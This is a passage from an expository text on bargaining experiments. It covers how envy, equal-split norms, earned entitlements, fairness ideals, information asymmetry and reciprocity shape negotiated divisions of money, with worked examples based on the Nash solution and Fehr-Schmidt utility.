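According to Navarro and Veszteg, earlier work, including Roth and Malouf's *Shared information in bargaining* (1982), suggests that this bias towards equal money depends on what bargainers know about each other's payoffs. Envy and a norm of equal money would both require bargainers to know both payoffs.

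Across all twelve situations, equal money matched 46% of deals, a rule called "deal-me-out" matched 43%, and the Nash solution for self-interested people matched 28%. Deal-me-out gives both people equal money unless one would do better with their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest. It had the smallest average distance from the actual deals. Equal money's average distance was among the largest, because pairs that did not choose equal money often ended up far from it.

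Deal-me-out describes well when people share equally, but not what they do otherwise. With fallbacks of 90 and 30 hens, it predicts a 90/60 split, which only 3 of the 76 pairs agreed to. Most pairs that did not split equally gave party 1 slightly more than its fallback, usually 5 to 15 hens more. Envy can explain why party 1 got some of the surplus but less than half.

Navarro and Veszteg repeated the experiment with 84 new participants, using tokens instead of hens and different exchange rates instead of eggs and taxes. The results were similar, so the farm story does not seem to have caused them.

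### Risk aversion, fairness or a norm

Risk aversion is the usual way to adjust the Nash solution, but it cannot explain the weak response to fallbacks, because it doesn't lower the combined effect below 1 under either common assumption about how it varies with money. The effect is still exactly 1 if people's aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on how much money they have. Anbarci and Feltovich report that it is at least 1 if aversion depends on the size of the gamble relative to their money.

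Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) also tried a model in which people make random mistakes, more often when a mistake loses them little, but it had mixed success at best. A simple model in which people care about the other party's payoff explained the main results. Some models of this kind would not explain them. For example, lasting envy over relative payoffs, if equally strong on both sides, predicts the same split as self-interest. To weaken the split's response to disagreement payoffs, the concern has to depend on who is ahead or on how far the split is from equal.

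The comparison with the demand game is the strongest evidence that something other than preferences affects the split. People with the same preferences, the same total and the same kinds of fallback should respond to the fallbacks about equally in both procedures. Yet when both fallbacks were below half, the combined effect was 0.675 in free-form bargaining and 0.254 in the demand game. Anbarci and Feltovich attribute the difference to uncertainty. In the demand game, two people who cannot talk have to guess the same split, and 50/50 is the obvious guess. In that game 62% of pairs succeeded, compared with 80% in free-form bargaining. A split that people choose because they expect others to choose it is called a *focal point*, and people can choose one without disliking inequality.

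Free-form bargainers can make several offers, so they need a focal point less. An equal split could still help them settle quickly, and some people may think it is the proper thing to do. An experiment by Werner Güth and colleagues in 2001 suggests that people treat an exactly equal split differently from a nearly equal one. Proposers in an ultimatum game could demand either 85% or one other share, which was 45%, 50% or 55% depending on the version. They demanded 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly 50%. Fehr-Schmidt utility changes only gradually between 45% and 55%, so it doesn't explain such a sharp difference.

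Envy and the 50/50 norm probably both affect free-form bargains. The norm better explains why so many pairs choose exactly 50/50, especially when this costs one of them money. When pairs abandon 50/50, the better-placed person usually gets less than half of the surplus, which envy explains better. The norm can explain those deals only if people also use 50/50 as a starting point and move away from it reluctantly.

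An experiment in which the parties split $100, with fallbacks of $45 for party 1 and zero for party 2, would separate the two explanations better than these experiments do. An equal split would still give each party more than their fallback, so the norm would keep the split at 50/50. Party 1 would get about $65.60 under lasting envy of α = 0.5 and $72.50 under self-interest.

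## When the shares were earned

Equal shares are an obvious standard when the experimenters supply the money, because neither person has a better claim to it. Many negotiators, however, divide something they produced, and both may think equal shares would be unfair. If party 1 brought in $75 of the $100, party 2 might not envy party 1 for keeping $70, and party 1 might resent a 50/50 split. Fehr-Schmidt utility can't represent these feelings, because it depends only on the two payoffs, not on how the parties got the money.

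### A fair share other than half

In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, each party has a view of the fraction of the total that is due to it, s. If it gets a fraction x, its utility is

x − β(x − s)².

Here β is the weight the party puts on fairness, not guilt. The formula is the quadratic penalty described earlier, and with $100 to divide, β is 100 times the k used there. The two parties can have different values of β and s. Utility is again zero without a deal, so a party's minimum acceptable share is

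[1 + 2βs − √(1 + 4βs)] / (2β).

This is close to zero for a party that hardly cares about fairness, and it approaches s as β grows.

Suppose both parties think 75/25 is fair and have equal bargaining power. Birkeland and Tungodden prove that the Nash solution then lies between 75/25 and 50/50. At 75/25 neither party feels any unfairness, and a small departure adds almost no penalty because the penalty is flat there. Moving a dollar to party 2 raises its gain by 4% and lowers party 1's by only 1.3%, so the Nash product rises. The penalties grow as the split moves closer to equality, so the solution stops short of 50/50. If both parties put a weight of 4 on unfairness, party 1 gets about $70. At 50/50, party 2 would be better off giving some of the money back.

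The table shows party 1's share of the $100 when it thinks $75 is due to it.

| Party 1's weight on fairness (β) | Party 2 agrees and has the same weight | Party 2 cares only about money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 65.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 68.4 |

When the parties agree on the fair division and have the same weight β, the split lies about 1/(1 + β) of the way from the fair division to 50/50, which is half of the way at β = 1 and a fifth at β = 4.

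A party that gets less than it thinks fair would get more if it had a larger weight or a larger claim. In the last column, raising party 1's claim from $75 to $80 at a weight of 4 increases its share from $65.30 to $68.10. A modest claim can reduce a party's share. With the same weight, a party that thinks it is due only $25 gets about $32 from a self-interested party, but it would have gotten half if it didn't care about fairness.

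The envy weights don't affect the split when party 1's bargaining power, w, equals the share s that both parties think party 1 should get. If both think 75/25 is fair and w is 0.75, the weighted Nash solution is 75/25 whatever the envy weights are. The 50/50 result for equally placed parties is the special case in which w and s are both one half.

### Claims that add up to more than the whole

People who produce something together can disagree about what counts as a contribution. Birkeland and Tungodden imagine two executives bargaining over a bonus, one whose business depends on the oil price and one whose business depends on the aluminium price. Person 1 produces one unit, which sells at a price of 1/4, and person 2 produces a quarter of a unit, which sells at a price of 3 per unit, so their output is worth 1/4 and 3/4 of the total. Person 1 can argue that prices are luck and that shares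 should follow quantities, which would give person 1 a share of 4/5. Person 2 can argue that each should keep the value they produced, which would give person 2 a share of 3/4.

If both have a weight of 8, person 1 will accept no less than 54% and person 2 no less than 50%. Those minimums add up to 104% of the money, so no deal is acceptable to both. This happens even without hidden envy, because a party's minimum rises towards its claim as its weight grows, and that claim can be more than half.

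A deal always exists if the two agree on what is fair, because each prefers the fair division to nothing. If both executives agreed that each should keep the value they produced, then at the same weights both would accept any share between 12.5% and 50% for person 1.

With claims of 4/5 and 3/4, such breakdowns require both people to have a weight of about 6.6 or more. Birkeland and Tungodden argue that 8 is not extreme, because the average weights in two earlier studies were 6.0 and 7.7. If both weights are 6.0, a deal is still possible, but only if person 1 gets between 51% and 53%.

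The figure of 7.7 comes from an experiment in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), and it seems to be twice what it should be. The paper's formula divides the penalty by twice the total, so its estimates imply a median weight of about 3.8. Two people with that weight could agree easily, but weights vary greatly, and about 44% of people in the estimated distribution have weights above 6.6. If the executives' weights were drawn at random from that distribution, roughly three in ten pairs with these claims would fail to agree.

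The experiment also gives a reason to expect conflicting claims, because its participants disagreed about what was fair. Each of 96 business students in Norway chose how much of 300 kroner to invest, and chance decided whether the investment doubled or quadrupled. The students then proposed how to divide a pair's combined proceeds, and a random draw decided whose proposal counted. Cappelen and colleagues jointly estimated how common each view of fairness was and how much weight people gave to fairness. By their estimate, 43.5% of the students thought equal shares were fair, 38.1% thought shares should follow the amounts invested, and 18.4% thought people should keep whatever their investment earned.

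### Deals over earned money

The typing experiment that Birkeland and Tungodden described included 97 bargains between people who had typed different amounts or had different rates per word. All 15 pairs with the same output and rate split the money equally, but 51% of the 97 bargains did not end in an equal split. In a questionnaire afterwards, 96% of participants said an unequal division was justifiable when output or rates differed.

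Fairness can therefore explain the unequal splits better than the equal ones. Nearly everyone rejected equality as a principle, yet 49% of the pairs split the money equally. Pairs who cared only about money would have split it almost equally too, at about 51/49, because each refusal cost just 4% of the total. Opposing claims that cancelled out could also have produced equal splits.

In 96 of the 97 bargains, the outcome lay between an equal split and the split another common fairness principle would give. Birkeland and Tungodden treat this as support for their model, but two self-interested bargainers would usually land in that range too, since it includes an equal split.

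No pair's negotiation broke down because of conflicting principles, though disagreement seemed to slow people down. Of the 97 unequal pairs, 22 took more than five rounds, compared with one of the 15 equal pairs. The longest negotiations typically ended in an equal division. Birkeland and Tungodden suggest that concern for fairness may weaken in later rounds.

Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, asked people for their views before they bargained. Students in Vienna took a general knowledge quiz in pairs. The winner earned a claim to 1,660 points and the loser a claim to 830, but there was an 11 in 12 chance that the budget would shrink to 2,050 points, too few to meet both claims. The pair then had 15 minutes to agree on a division, or both got nothing. The claims had no legal force at this stage, so the two bargained from equal positions.

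Just before bargaining, each student wrote down what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The average answer gave the winner 62.8%, a little less than the two thirds that the claims implied. Even the losers thought the winner should get 61.6%. The winner's actual share averaged 60.5%, and only 11% of agreements were equal splits. In Birkeland and Tungodden's model, two people who both think 62.8% is fair will settle on 60.5% if their weights are about 4.6. That is between the earlier studies' estimates of 3.8 and 6.0, which is encouraging because the researchers did not design the model for this experiment.

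Conflicting views also prolonged the bargaining. Pairs whose views were compatible took about seven minutes to agree, and pairs whose combined claims exceeded the total took about twelve. The evidence linking conflicting views to breakdowns is much weaker. The seven pairs who failed to agree had views that were further apart on average (4.8 percentage points, compared with 2 among the pairs who agreed), but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

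In an experiment reported in *Earned entitlements and risky investments in bargaining*, Büyükboyacı, Karagözoğlu and Küçükşenel (2026) credited the better performer in a quiz with 300 points of a joint fund and the other person with 100. The fund then changed to 200, 500 or 1,000 points before the two bargained over it. When chance determined the change, the better performer got 61% on average, whatever the final total. This is about halfway between an equal split and the 75% that a split in proportion to contributions would give.

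In other sessions, one of the two decided whether to gamble with the fund. Low contributors got a larger share if their gamble succeeded and a smaller one if it failed, but the result did not affect the shares of high contributors who gambled. The researchers also surveyed outside observers, who thought it more appropriate for the high contributor to decide. A person's claim to a share can therefore depend on who had the right to take a risk as well as on who produced the money.

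According to Büyükboyacı and colleagues, Karagözoğlu and Riedl (2015) found in *Information, Uncertainty, and Entitlements in Bargaining* that equal splits were more common when participants didn't know who had performed better or when luck helped determine the total.

### Principles or bargaining positions?

People may choose the fairness principle that earns them the most. Cappelen and colleagues tested for this by comparing divisions where all three principles implied equal shares with divisions where the principles differed. When they differed, a student who always picked the most favourable principle could have justified keeping 59% on average instead of 50%. But students kept 73% when the principles differed and 71% when they agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, nobody in that experiment had to persuade the other person to accept the division.

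Luhan, Poulsen and Roos (2019), in *Money or morality*, studied the same question in free-form bargaining. Their 72 students in Bochum earned money in three ways: a quiz resembling an intelligence test (talent), a tedious task of counting ones on a screen (effort), and a coin toss (luck). Pairs then had five minutes to agree on how to divide their combined earnings. They could send offers and messages at any time, and neither person got anything if they failed to agree. Each student bargained with five different partners and was paid for one of the five bargains.

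Beforehand, the students judged how two imaginary people should divide money earned from the same three sources. Luhan and colleagues matched the answers to four ideals. Under each ideal, people keep the earnings they are responsible for and share the rest equally. Suppose person A earned €12 from the quiz, €8 from counting and €3 from the coin, while person B earned €5, €12 and nothing, for a total of €40.

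| Ideal | People keep their earnings from | Person A's fair share | Students before bargaining | Students afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | nothing | €20.00 | 0% | 10% |
| Choice egalitarian | effort | €18.00 | 26% | 11% |
| Meritocratic | effort and talent | €21.50 | 44% | 35% |
| Libertarian | effort, talent and luck | €23.00 | 29% | 44% |

Only 47% of the students held the same ideal before and after. Their ideals also had little to do with their offers. Among opening offers that fitted only one ideal, 70% of higher earners' offers were libertarian and 52% of lower earners' offers were egalitarian. Higher earners whose stated ideal was not the most profitable one followed the most profitable ideal in 92% of their opening offers and their stated ideal in 3%. Lower earners were less opportunistic. In the same situation, a third followed their stated ideal, 7% followed the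 most profitable one, and most offered something else.

The final agreements were more mixed. Of the 58 that fitted a single ideal, 33% were libertarian, 31% choice egalitarian, 24% egalitarian and 12% meritocratic.

Luhan and colleagues predicted these agreements with a version of the Nash solution in which each party has a claim, in money, and accepts no less than a fraction μ of it. With equal power, each party gets its minimum plus half of whatever remains, so party 1 gets

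½Y + ½μ(c₁ − c₂),

where Y is the total and c₁ and c₂ are the claims. This is what happens if envy has the linear form used in earlier sections but starts at a party's claim instead of at an equal split. Each dollar short of the claim then costs an extra 2α, and μ equals 2α/(1 + 2α).

The formula explained 96% of the variation in accepted offers when Luhan and colleagues based the claims on the students' bargaining behaviour. In that case, they assumed that the higher earner claimed all of their own earnings and the lower earner claimed about 73% of their own and 27% of the partner's. When they based the claims on the ideals that students had stated beforehand, the formula still explained 94.5%, though the typical error rose from €0.85 to €1.02.

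These percentages overstate how well the formula works. The total varied from pair to pair, so even predicting an equal split would have explained some of the variation. Luhan and colleagues also worked out the opportunistic claims from offers in the same bargains, so the 96% shows only how well the formula fits those bargains after the fact. The 94.5% is a fairer test because participants stated their ideals before bargaining.

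The estimated μ, about 0.99, also makes no sense as a measure of preferences. It implies an α of about 50. In the example, person A would claim €23 and person B €18.60, and at this μ they would accept no less than €22.77 and €18.41, which add up to more than the €40 available. Both people should therefore refuse the €22.18 and €17.82 that the formula predicts, yet the estimate comes from offers that people accepted. With μ close to 1, the formula puts the deal midway between the two sides' demands. That may be a useful rule for predicting agreements, but it describes how people haggle and doesn't measure how much they mind receiving less than their due.

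### The cost of letting s vary

An average share of 61% for the high contributor, as in the experiment with the joint fund, fits Birkeland and Tungodden's model if both people think 75% is fair and have a weight of 0.8. It fits equally well if both think 63% is fair and have a weight of about 5.5. The observed split is not enough to tell these two very different kinds of people apart. If s can also differ between the parties, the model can match almost any division, as the weighted Nash solution can when w is free. Fehr-Schmidt utility is easier to prove wrong because its reference point is always an equal split.

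*Alternating-Offers Bargaining with Nash Bargaining Fairness Concerns* (2023) removes this freedom by making the Nash split itself the reference point. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights that the parties put on fairness, party 1's fair share is

w(1 + λ₁) / [w(1 + λ₁) + (1 − w)(1 + λ₂)].

With equal power, a party with λ = 1 facing a self-interested one considers two thirds its fair share, and it gets that share if the delay between offers is very short. In this model, however, a party's fair share rises with its power and its concern for fairness, not with its contribution. If two people are equal in power and concern for fairness, the reference point is 50/50 even when one of them produced everything. The model therefore can't explain why shares follow production, and it was presented without an experimental test.

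Measuring s before the bargaining is a better solution, but the timing matters. In Gächter and Riedl's main experiment, students gave their opinions after learning whether they had won the quiz, and these opinions helped to predict individual agreements. The correlation with the winner's final share was 0.55 for winners' opinions and 0.31 for losers'. Gächter and Riedl also asked another 22 pairs before they took the quiz. Their average opinion and average agreement were both about 62%, but the opinions did not predict which pairs would agree on more or less than that. People who don't yet know which side they will be on can therefore indicate the typical deal. Predicting a particular deal requires asking the two parties after they know which side they are on, and by then their answers may partly be bargaining positions.

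Asking people about fairness can also change what they consider fair. Luhan and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Cappelen and other researchers asked some participants to reflect on fairness before they produced anything. An estimated 20% of that group thought equal shares were fair, compared with an estimated 43.5% of those who had not been asked. In their own experiment, Luhan and colleagues found that the first questionnaire had no significant effect on how people bargained.

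Even if nobody can ask the parties, their contributions limit the predicted split. In both experiments where a quiz gave one person the larger claim, the average deal lay between an equal split and a split in proportion to the claims. For someone who contributed $75 of the $100, that means between $50 and $75. This range is wide compared with the effect of lasting envy, which at any strength moved the split in the $40 fallback example by less than $15.

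## What a penalty on unequal outcomes leaves out

Replacing the equal split with an earned share changes which deals count as unfair, but the penalty still depends only on how much money each party ends up with. People also react to things that don't change either amount, such as what the other side could have offered instead, so an α measured in one setting can predict the wrong split in another.

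### What the proposer could have offered instead

Suppose a proposer offers 2 points out of 10 and keeps 8. A responder with Fehr-Schmidt utility refuses if α is above one third, whatever else the proposer could have offered.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested whether refusals depend on the proposer's alternatives. They used mini-ultimatum games, in which the proposer chooses between only two splits. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. When the alternative was 5/5, 44% of responders refused the 8/2 split, compared with 27% when it was 2/8 and 9% when it was 10/0. When both options were 8/2, so that the proposer had no real choice, 18% refused.

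Estimating envy from the version with 5/5 would imply that 44% of people have an α above one third, while the version with 10/0 would imply 9% for the same offer. The version without a choice is probably the cleanest measure of envy, because an offer that nobody chose can't be a sign of greed. If so, the unequal result alone accounts for about two fifths of the refusals in the 5/5 version, and the rest are a response to the proposer passing up an equal split.

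In a real negotiation, this would show up as party 2 dropping its objection to a low offer after learning that party 1 could not have offered more. A worker might accept a wage from a manager bound by a pay scale but refuse the same wage from an owner who could pay more. An α estimated from ordinary ultimatum games is too high for the manager's offer. This reaction to what the other party could have offered may also be one reason Nunnari and Pozzi found much higher envy in games than in choices that one person makes alone.

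Falk and colleagues concluded only that models based solely on the distribution of money cannot fully capture how people punish unkind behaviour. Fehr, who helped design the envy model, was one of the experimenters. A user of the model can also reply that in most negotiations the parties are free to agree on any split, including an equal one, so it does little harm if α measures envy and retaliation together. It becomes a problem when somebody applies that α to a case where party 1 cannot offer an equal split.

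### Refusals that cost the proposer nothing

Envy explains refusals in the ultimatum game because refusing takes away the proposer's money. In the *impunity game*, which Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick introduced in 1995, a responder who refuses an offer of s out of 10 gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps 10 − s.

If s is less than half, the responder's Fehr-Schmidt utility is s − α(10 − 2s) after accepting and −α(10 − s) after refusing. The difference is

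(1 + α)s,

which is positive for any offer above zero. Envy makes accepting more attractive, since refusing leaves the responder even further behind. With relative-payoff utility the difference is simply s. Neither function gives an envious responder any reason to refuse.

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025), in *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, had 2,572 people play either the ultimatum game or the impunity game online, with 10 US cents or 10 British pence to divide. Responders stated the lowest offer they would accept. In the impunity game the proposer never learned of a refusal, so responders couldn't use one to send a message. In some sessions of the second experiment, participants were asked to decide according to what they thought was morally right.

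| Sessions | Average minimum out of 10, ultimatum | Average minimum out of 10, impunity | Demanded half, ultimatum | Demanded half, impunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 3.96 | 3.08 | 49% | 32% |
| Second experiment, ordinary instructions | 4.04 | 3.39 | 47% | 37% |
| Second experiment, moral instructions | 3.97 | 4.23 | 50% | 56% |

With ordinary instructions, the average minimum that responders demanded was only about a fifth lower when refusing could not hurt the proposer than it was in the ultimatum game. Most of what they demanded in the ultimatum game therefore doesn't seem to depend on their power to reduce the proposer's money.

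One could defend the envy model by assuming that responders stop comparing shares once they refuse. Refusing is then worth zero in both games, and the predicted minimum is α/(1 + 2α) in both. The observed minimums in the impunity game lie between this prediction and the zero predicted if envy persists after refusal, and they are closer to α/(1 + 2α). But this defence cannot explain why the moral instructions raised the average minimum in the impunity game by 0.84 without changing anybody's payoffs. The instructions had no significant effect on responders in the ultimatum game.

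Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara conclude that personal norms, people's own standards of right and wrong, influence responders. Participants in the first experiment also answered a questionnaire about moral values. Those who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity set higher minimums in both games. Those who put more weight on care and fairness set lower minimums in the impunity game, perhaps because they saw no point in refusing when it changed nothing for the proposer.

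The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the stakes were small. Refusing three cents costs almost nothing, and people refuse less often in the ultimatum game when stakes are very high. Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara acknowledge this but note that moderate changes in stakes have had little effect in similar games. The comparison between the two games is more reliable than the size of the minimums, because the stakes were the same in both.

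Outside the laboratory, a sign of a motive that this penalty leaves out would be a party that turns down money even though this hurts nobody else, such as an applicant who refuses a low wage knowing that the firm will hire somebody else at the same wage tomorrow. In the Nash prediction, the least such a person will accept does not depend on how well the other side does after a breakdown. The formula for envy that ends with the talks therefore fits this person better than the formula for lasting envy. If the other side has a $40 fallback and α = 0.5, it predicts a split of 57.5/42.5 instead of 62.5/37.5.

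### When one side cannot see the other's payoff

People can't envy a payoff they don't know about. In 1979 Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs bargain over 100 lottery tickets, where each person's tickets gave them a chance of winning their own cash prize. In some games one prize was three times the other, so equal expected winnings required giving 75 tickets to the person with the smaller prize. Agreements moved towards that split when both people knew both prizes, but stayed close to 50 tickets each when each person knew only their own prize.

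Envy can explain the first result, just as it explained the unequal division of hens that laid different numbers of eggs. In the second case people could still compare tickets, the only thing they could both see, and they seem to have settled on equal numbers of them.

Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, varied each side's information separately. Their 374 participants played 30 rounds as buyers or sellers, with a new partner drawn at random each round. The good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 units, and all four combinations were equally likely. The buyer named a price, and if the seller refused, both earned nothing. Buyers always knew their own value and sellers their own cost. The table shows the last ten rounds, as percentages of the gain from trade. The *gap* is the buyer's earnings minus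 the seller's, and counts as zero when the seller refused or earned more than the buyer.

| Who knew both the value and the cost | Gap | Seller's earnings | Refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 | 39.0 | 11.8 |
| Seller only | 20.1 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
| Buyer only | 20.6 | 34.5 | 10.6 |
| Neither | 25.0 | 31.9 | 13.9 |

Hiding information from one side doubled the gap, and hiding it from both widened the gap by almost 150%. The refusal rate hardly changed, so the extra inequality came from deals that sellers accepted.

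A seller who can't see the buyer's value can still envy the buyer, because a seller who knows that the value is either 70 or 90 can work out the average gap. A seller with a cost of 10 and α = 1 who knows the buyer's value insists on a third of the gain, so the lowest acceptable price is 30 when the value is 70 and about 36.7 when it is 90. If both kinds of buyer make the same offer and the seller can't tell them apart, the lowest acceptable price is halfway between, at 33.3. The low-value buyer then pays more than if the seller knew the value, and the high-value buyer pays less. The gap would average 32% of the gain, compared with 33% when the seller knows the value. Envy therefore predicts almost no change on average in this case, where the actual gap doubled.

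When only the buyer knew everything, high-value buyers offered 6.8 units less than under full information, which brought their offers to about the same level as those of low-value buyers. Huang and colleagues paid sellers to estimate how likely each offer was to have come from a low-value buyer, and for fairly low offers the sellers' estimates were well above the true figure.

Sellers also cared about what buyers knew. Sellers who had a cost of 30 and didn't know the buyer's value were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer when the buyer didn't know their cost. They may have assumed that the buyer thought the offer was fair. The mini-ultimatum games show the same concern with intentions.

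Huang and colleagues report that neither self-interest nor Fehr-Schmidt utility predicts how the results change with information. They suggest an explanation that keeps the dislike of inequality. A low price is less painful to accept if the seller believes the buyer gains little, so envious sellers have a reason to believe it. If this is right, people are still envious, but they avoid feeling envy when the facts allow that belief.

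Laboratory estimates of α come almost entirely from games in which both sides see everything, but a real buyer rarely knows the seller's cost. When one side keeps its accounts private, deals may become more lopsided without becoming rarer, and the envy-adjusted split is probably too equal. The better-informed party also has an incentive that the Nash calculation leaves out. In one experiment, sellers always earned more when they knew the buyer's value. Buyers never gained from knowing the seller's cost, and they did worse with that knowledge if the seller was also informed.

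### When an equal split makes the total smaller

Splitting a fixed $100 equally doesn't reduce the total, but in many real deals an equal split does. Two siblings who inherit a house, for example, may have to either sell it at a low price and share the proceeds, or let one of them keep it without being able to pay the other sibling half its value.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, gave pairs two or three fixed contracts to choose from. Their 112 participants in Norwich played 22 games, with two minutes in each to exchange proposals and written messages. Pairs that failed to agree earned nothing. In four of the games, the unequal contracts were 40/120 and 120/40, and the equal contract was 80/80, 70/70, 60/60 or 50/50.

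If bargainers are self-interested, the Nash solution is the contract with the largest product of the two payoffs. That product is 4,800 for the unequal contracts, compared with 4,900 for an equal contract of 70/70 and 3,600 for one of 60/60, so every pair should switch from the equal contract to an unequal one between those two games. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule predicts the equal contract in all four games. Almost all pairs chose the equal contract when it was 80/80, and its popularity declined gradually as its payoffs fell. In some of the 22 games, more than half of the pairs agreed on an unequal contract.

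A population with different levels of envy would produce a gradual decline. The envy model predicts less accurately when the equal contract gives both people less money than the alternative. Suppose the choice is between 50/50 and 60/240. With the pooled estimate of α = 0.467, the person who gets 60 has a utility of 60 − 84 = −24 and would rather have no deal. Leaving guilt aside, the Nash solution is 50/50 for any α above about 0.28. Yet pairs strongly tended to avoid the equal contract whenever it gave both people less, however unequal the alternative was. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) also found that pairs strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions when they bargained by claiming valuable objects on a screen.

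The lower α estimated from choices that one person makes alone fits better. At 0.24, the person who gets 60 has a utility of 16.8, and the Nash product is 4,032, compared with 2,500 for the equal contract. The lower figure may work here because the experimenters had fixed the contracts, so the person who stood to get 240 had not chosen to offer the other only 60.

Pairs also agreed on unequal contracts more often when the larger payoff was higher. The equal contract was 50/50 and the unequal ones gave one person 40, while the other person's payoff rose from 70 to 120 and then to 240. Galeotti and colleagues show that this pattern can occur even if everyone dislikes inequality, even though the person with 40 falls further behind each time. As the larger payoff rises, it matters more to the person who receives it, and this can outweigh the envy of a partner whose α is low. Their example uses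 a population with α values of 0.05, 0.3 and 1.

Two other results are harder to reconcile with the model. When there were two mirror-image unequal contracts, many pairs played rock-paper-scissors in the chat to decide who would get the larger payoff, and the loser almost always kept to the result. In the model, a fair lottery appeals to envious people beforehand. With 60/240 and 240/60 on offer and α = 0.467, it is worth 108 to each person, far more than an equal payoff of 50. But a loser with that α should back out afterwards, because the remaining deal is worth −24 to them. Losers seem to have felt bound by a fair procedure. When only one unequal contract was available, pairs hardly ever used rock-paper-scissors.

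The other result conflicts with Nash's independence axiom. On average, pairs chose the equal contract more often when there were two unequal contracts than when there was only one. If pairs followed the Nash solution, removing one of the unequal contracts would never make the equal one less popular. No value of α can explain the result, because the Nash solution satisfies the axiom whatever utilities people have. An equal contract apparently looks like a compromise when it lies between two others. Navarro and Veszteg's results supported the axiom, but in their test the equal split was also the obvious choice for people who wanted the most money in total.

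Studies of individual choices support the same conclusion. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel, who compared how well several utility functions predicted people's choices between divisions of money. Self-interest combined with wishes to raise both the total and the lowest payoff explained the choices best. Fehr and Schmidt's function did better than Bolton and Ockenfels's, but only because it often predicted the same choice as a concern for the person with the least. In 2002 James Andreoni and John Miller reported an experiment that varied how much the recipient gained for each token a dictator gave up. About 23% of dictators behaved selfishly, 14% equalised the payoffs, and 6% gave only when the recipient gained more than the gift cost the dictator.

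Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt replied to Engelmann and Strobel in 2006. They found that students of economics and business, on whom Engelmann and Strobel had relied, cared much more about the total than other people did. This limits how far the original experiment generalises, and it also means that the importance of equality depends on who is bargaining. The model is more likely to mislead when the total changes with the split. If an equal deal would waste money, the parties will probably accept more inequality than an α from the ultimatum game implies.

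### People outside the deal

The two-party formula also ignores people the deal affects who have no say in it. In Schwaninger's experiment, two bargainers divided 72 points and could give some to a powerless third person. In 94% of the deals that gave the third person anything, the two bargainers kept equal amounts.

Fehr-Schmidt utility for three people predicts this well. Each person compares their payoff with each of the other two, and each comparison counts for half. If the bargainers take 36 points each, neither envies anyone, but guilt toward the third person lowers each bargainer's utility to 36 − 18β. If all three people get 24, there is no envy or guilt, so each bargainer's utility is 24. A bargainer deciding alone would prefer equal thirds if their β were above two thirds.

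The outcome depends on both bargainers' guilt. Suppose one has a β of 0.45 and the other 0.7. The Nash product is about 653 if they keep everything and 576 if they share equally with the third person, so the third person gets nothing. If the second bargainer's β is 0.9 instead, the product from keeping everything falls to about 552, and all three get 24. The same person can therefore appear selfish with one partner and generous with another. In the experiment, the amount a bargainer's deals gave the third person varied by 21 points on average from one partner to another.

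With one guilt parameter for each bargainer, the model explained 79% of the variation in what the third person received. The better of two models in which people compare themselves with the group average explained 69%. In the first model, envy keeps the two bargainers' shares equal even though nobody ends up envious.

The prediction that the two bargainers get equal shares therefore still holds when a third person is present. But the predicted size of those shares is too high, because some of the money goes to someone who isn't in the calculation. Adding the third person to the utility function can correct this, although the result then depends on guilt, which is hard to measure in advance.

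Maria Montero showed in 2007 that a dislike of inequality can make divisions less equal when a deal needs only a majority vote. This happens because a person who rejects an offer risks being left out of the next deal, and envy makes being left out worse.

Suppose three people divide $100. A random draw decides who proposes a split, and the proposal passes if one other person supports it. If it fails, a new draw decides the next proposer, and the amount stays at $100. If all three care only about their own money, each expects $33.33 from a new round, so the proposer offers one of the others that amount, keeps $66.67 and gives the third person nothing. Now suppose all three have α = 1 and feel no guilt. The person left out has a utility of −50, which lowers everyone's expected utility from a new round to 10. An offer of $30 gives the proposer's partner a utility of 10, because the partner ends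 up $40 behind the proposer and half of that gap counts. The proposer can therefore keep $70. As α rises, the proposer's share approaches $75.

Only strong guilt would change this, because a proposer in this position would rather keep a dollar than give it to the excluded person if β is below two thirds. The experiments on majority bargaining that Schwaninger reviews nonetheless produced more equal outcomes than self-interest predicts. Proposers used their power more as they gained experience in tightly structured experiments, while coalition partners mostly kept equal shares in looser ones. These results don't confirm the proposer's larger share in the example, but they give no reason to assume that envy will protect the minority. The two-person formula is a poor guide whenever two parties can make a deal without the person who would object to it.

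### Reciprocity, wording and what they cost

*Reciprocity models* add a wish to reward kind acts and punish unkind ones. In 1998 David Levine proposed a simple version. Each person puts some weight on the other's money, and this weight depends partly on how the other person feels about them. If g₁ is party 1's basic altruism, g₂ is party 2's and λ measures how strongly people respond to each other's altruism, party 1's utility is

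x + y·(g₁ + λg₂)/(1 + λ).

Suppose a responder with g₁ = 0 and λ = 0.5 receives 2 points out of 10. If the responder thinks the proposer is spiteful, with g₂ = −0.9, the weight on the proposer's money is −0.3. Accepting is worth 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the responder refuses. If the responder thinks the proposer is indifferent, with g₂ = 0, accepting is worth 2. A proposer who passes up 5/5 looks more spiteful than one who passes up 10/0, so a responder may refuse the offer in the first case and accept it in the second.

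Other models measure how kind the offer itself was. In Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's 2004 model, an offer is unkind if it is less than halfway between the least and the most the proposer could have given. Falk and Fischbacher's 2006 model multiplies the gap between the two payoffs by a factor that measures how deliberate the unkindness was. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have been more generous without falling behind the responder, and ε if the proposer had no reasonable alternative. The value of ε is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the responder minds inequality for its own sake. The table applies both models to the offer of 2 out of 10.

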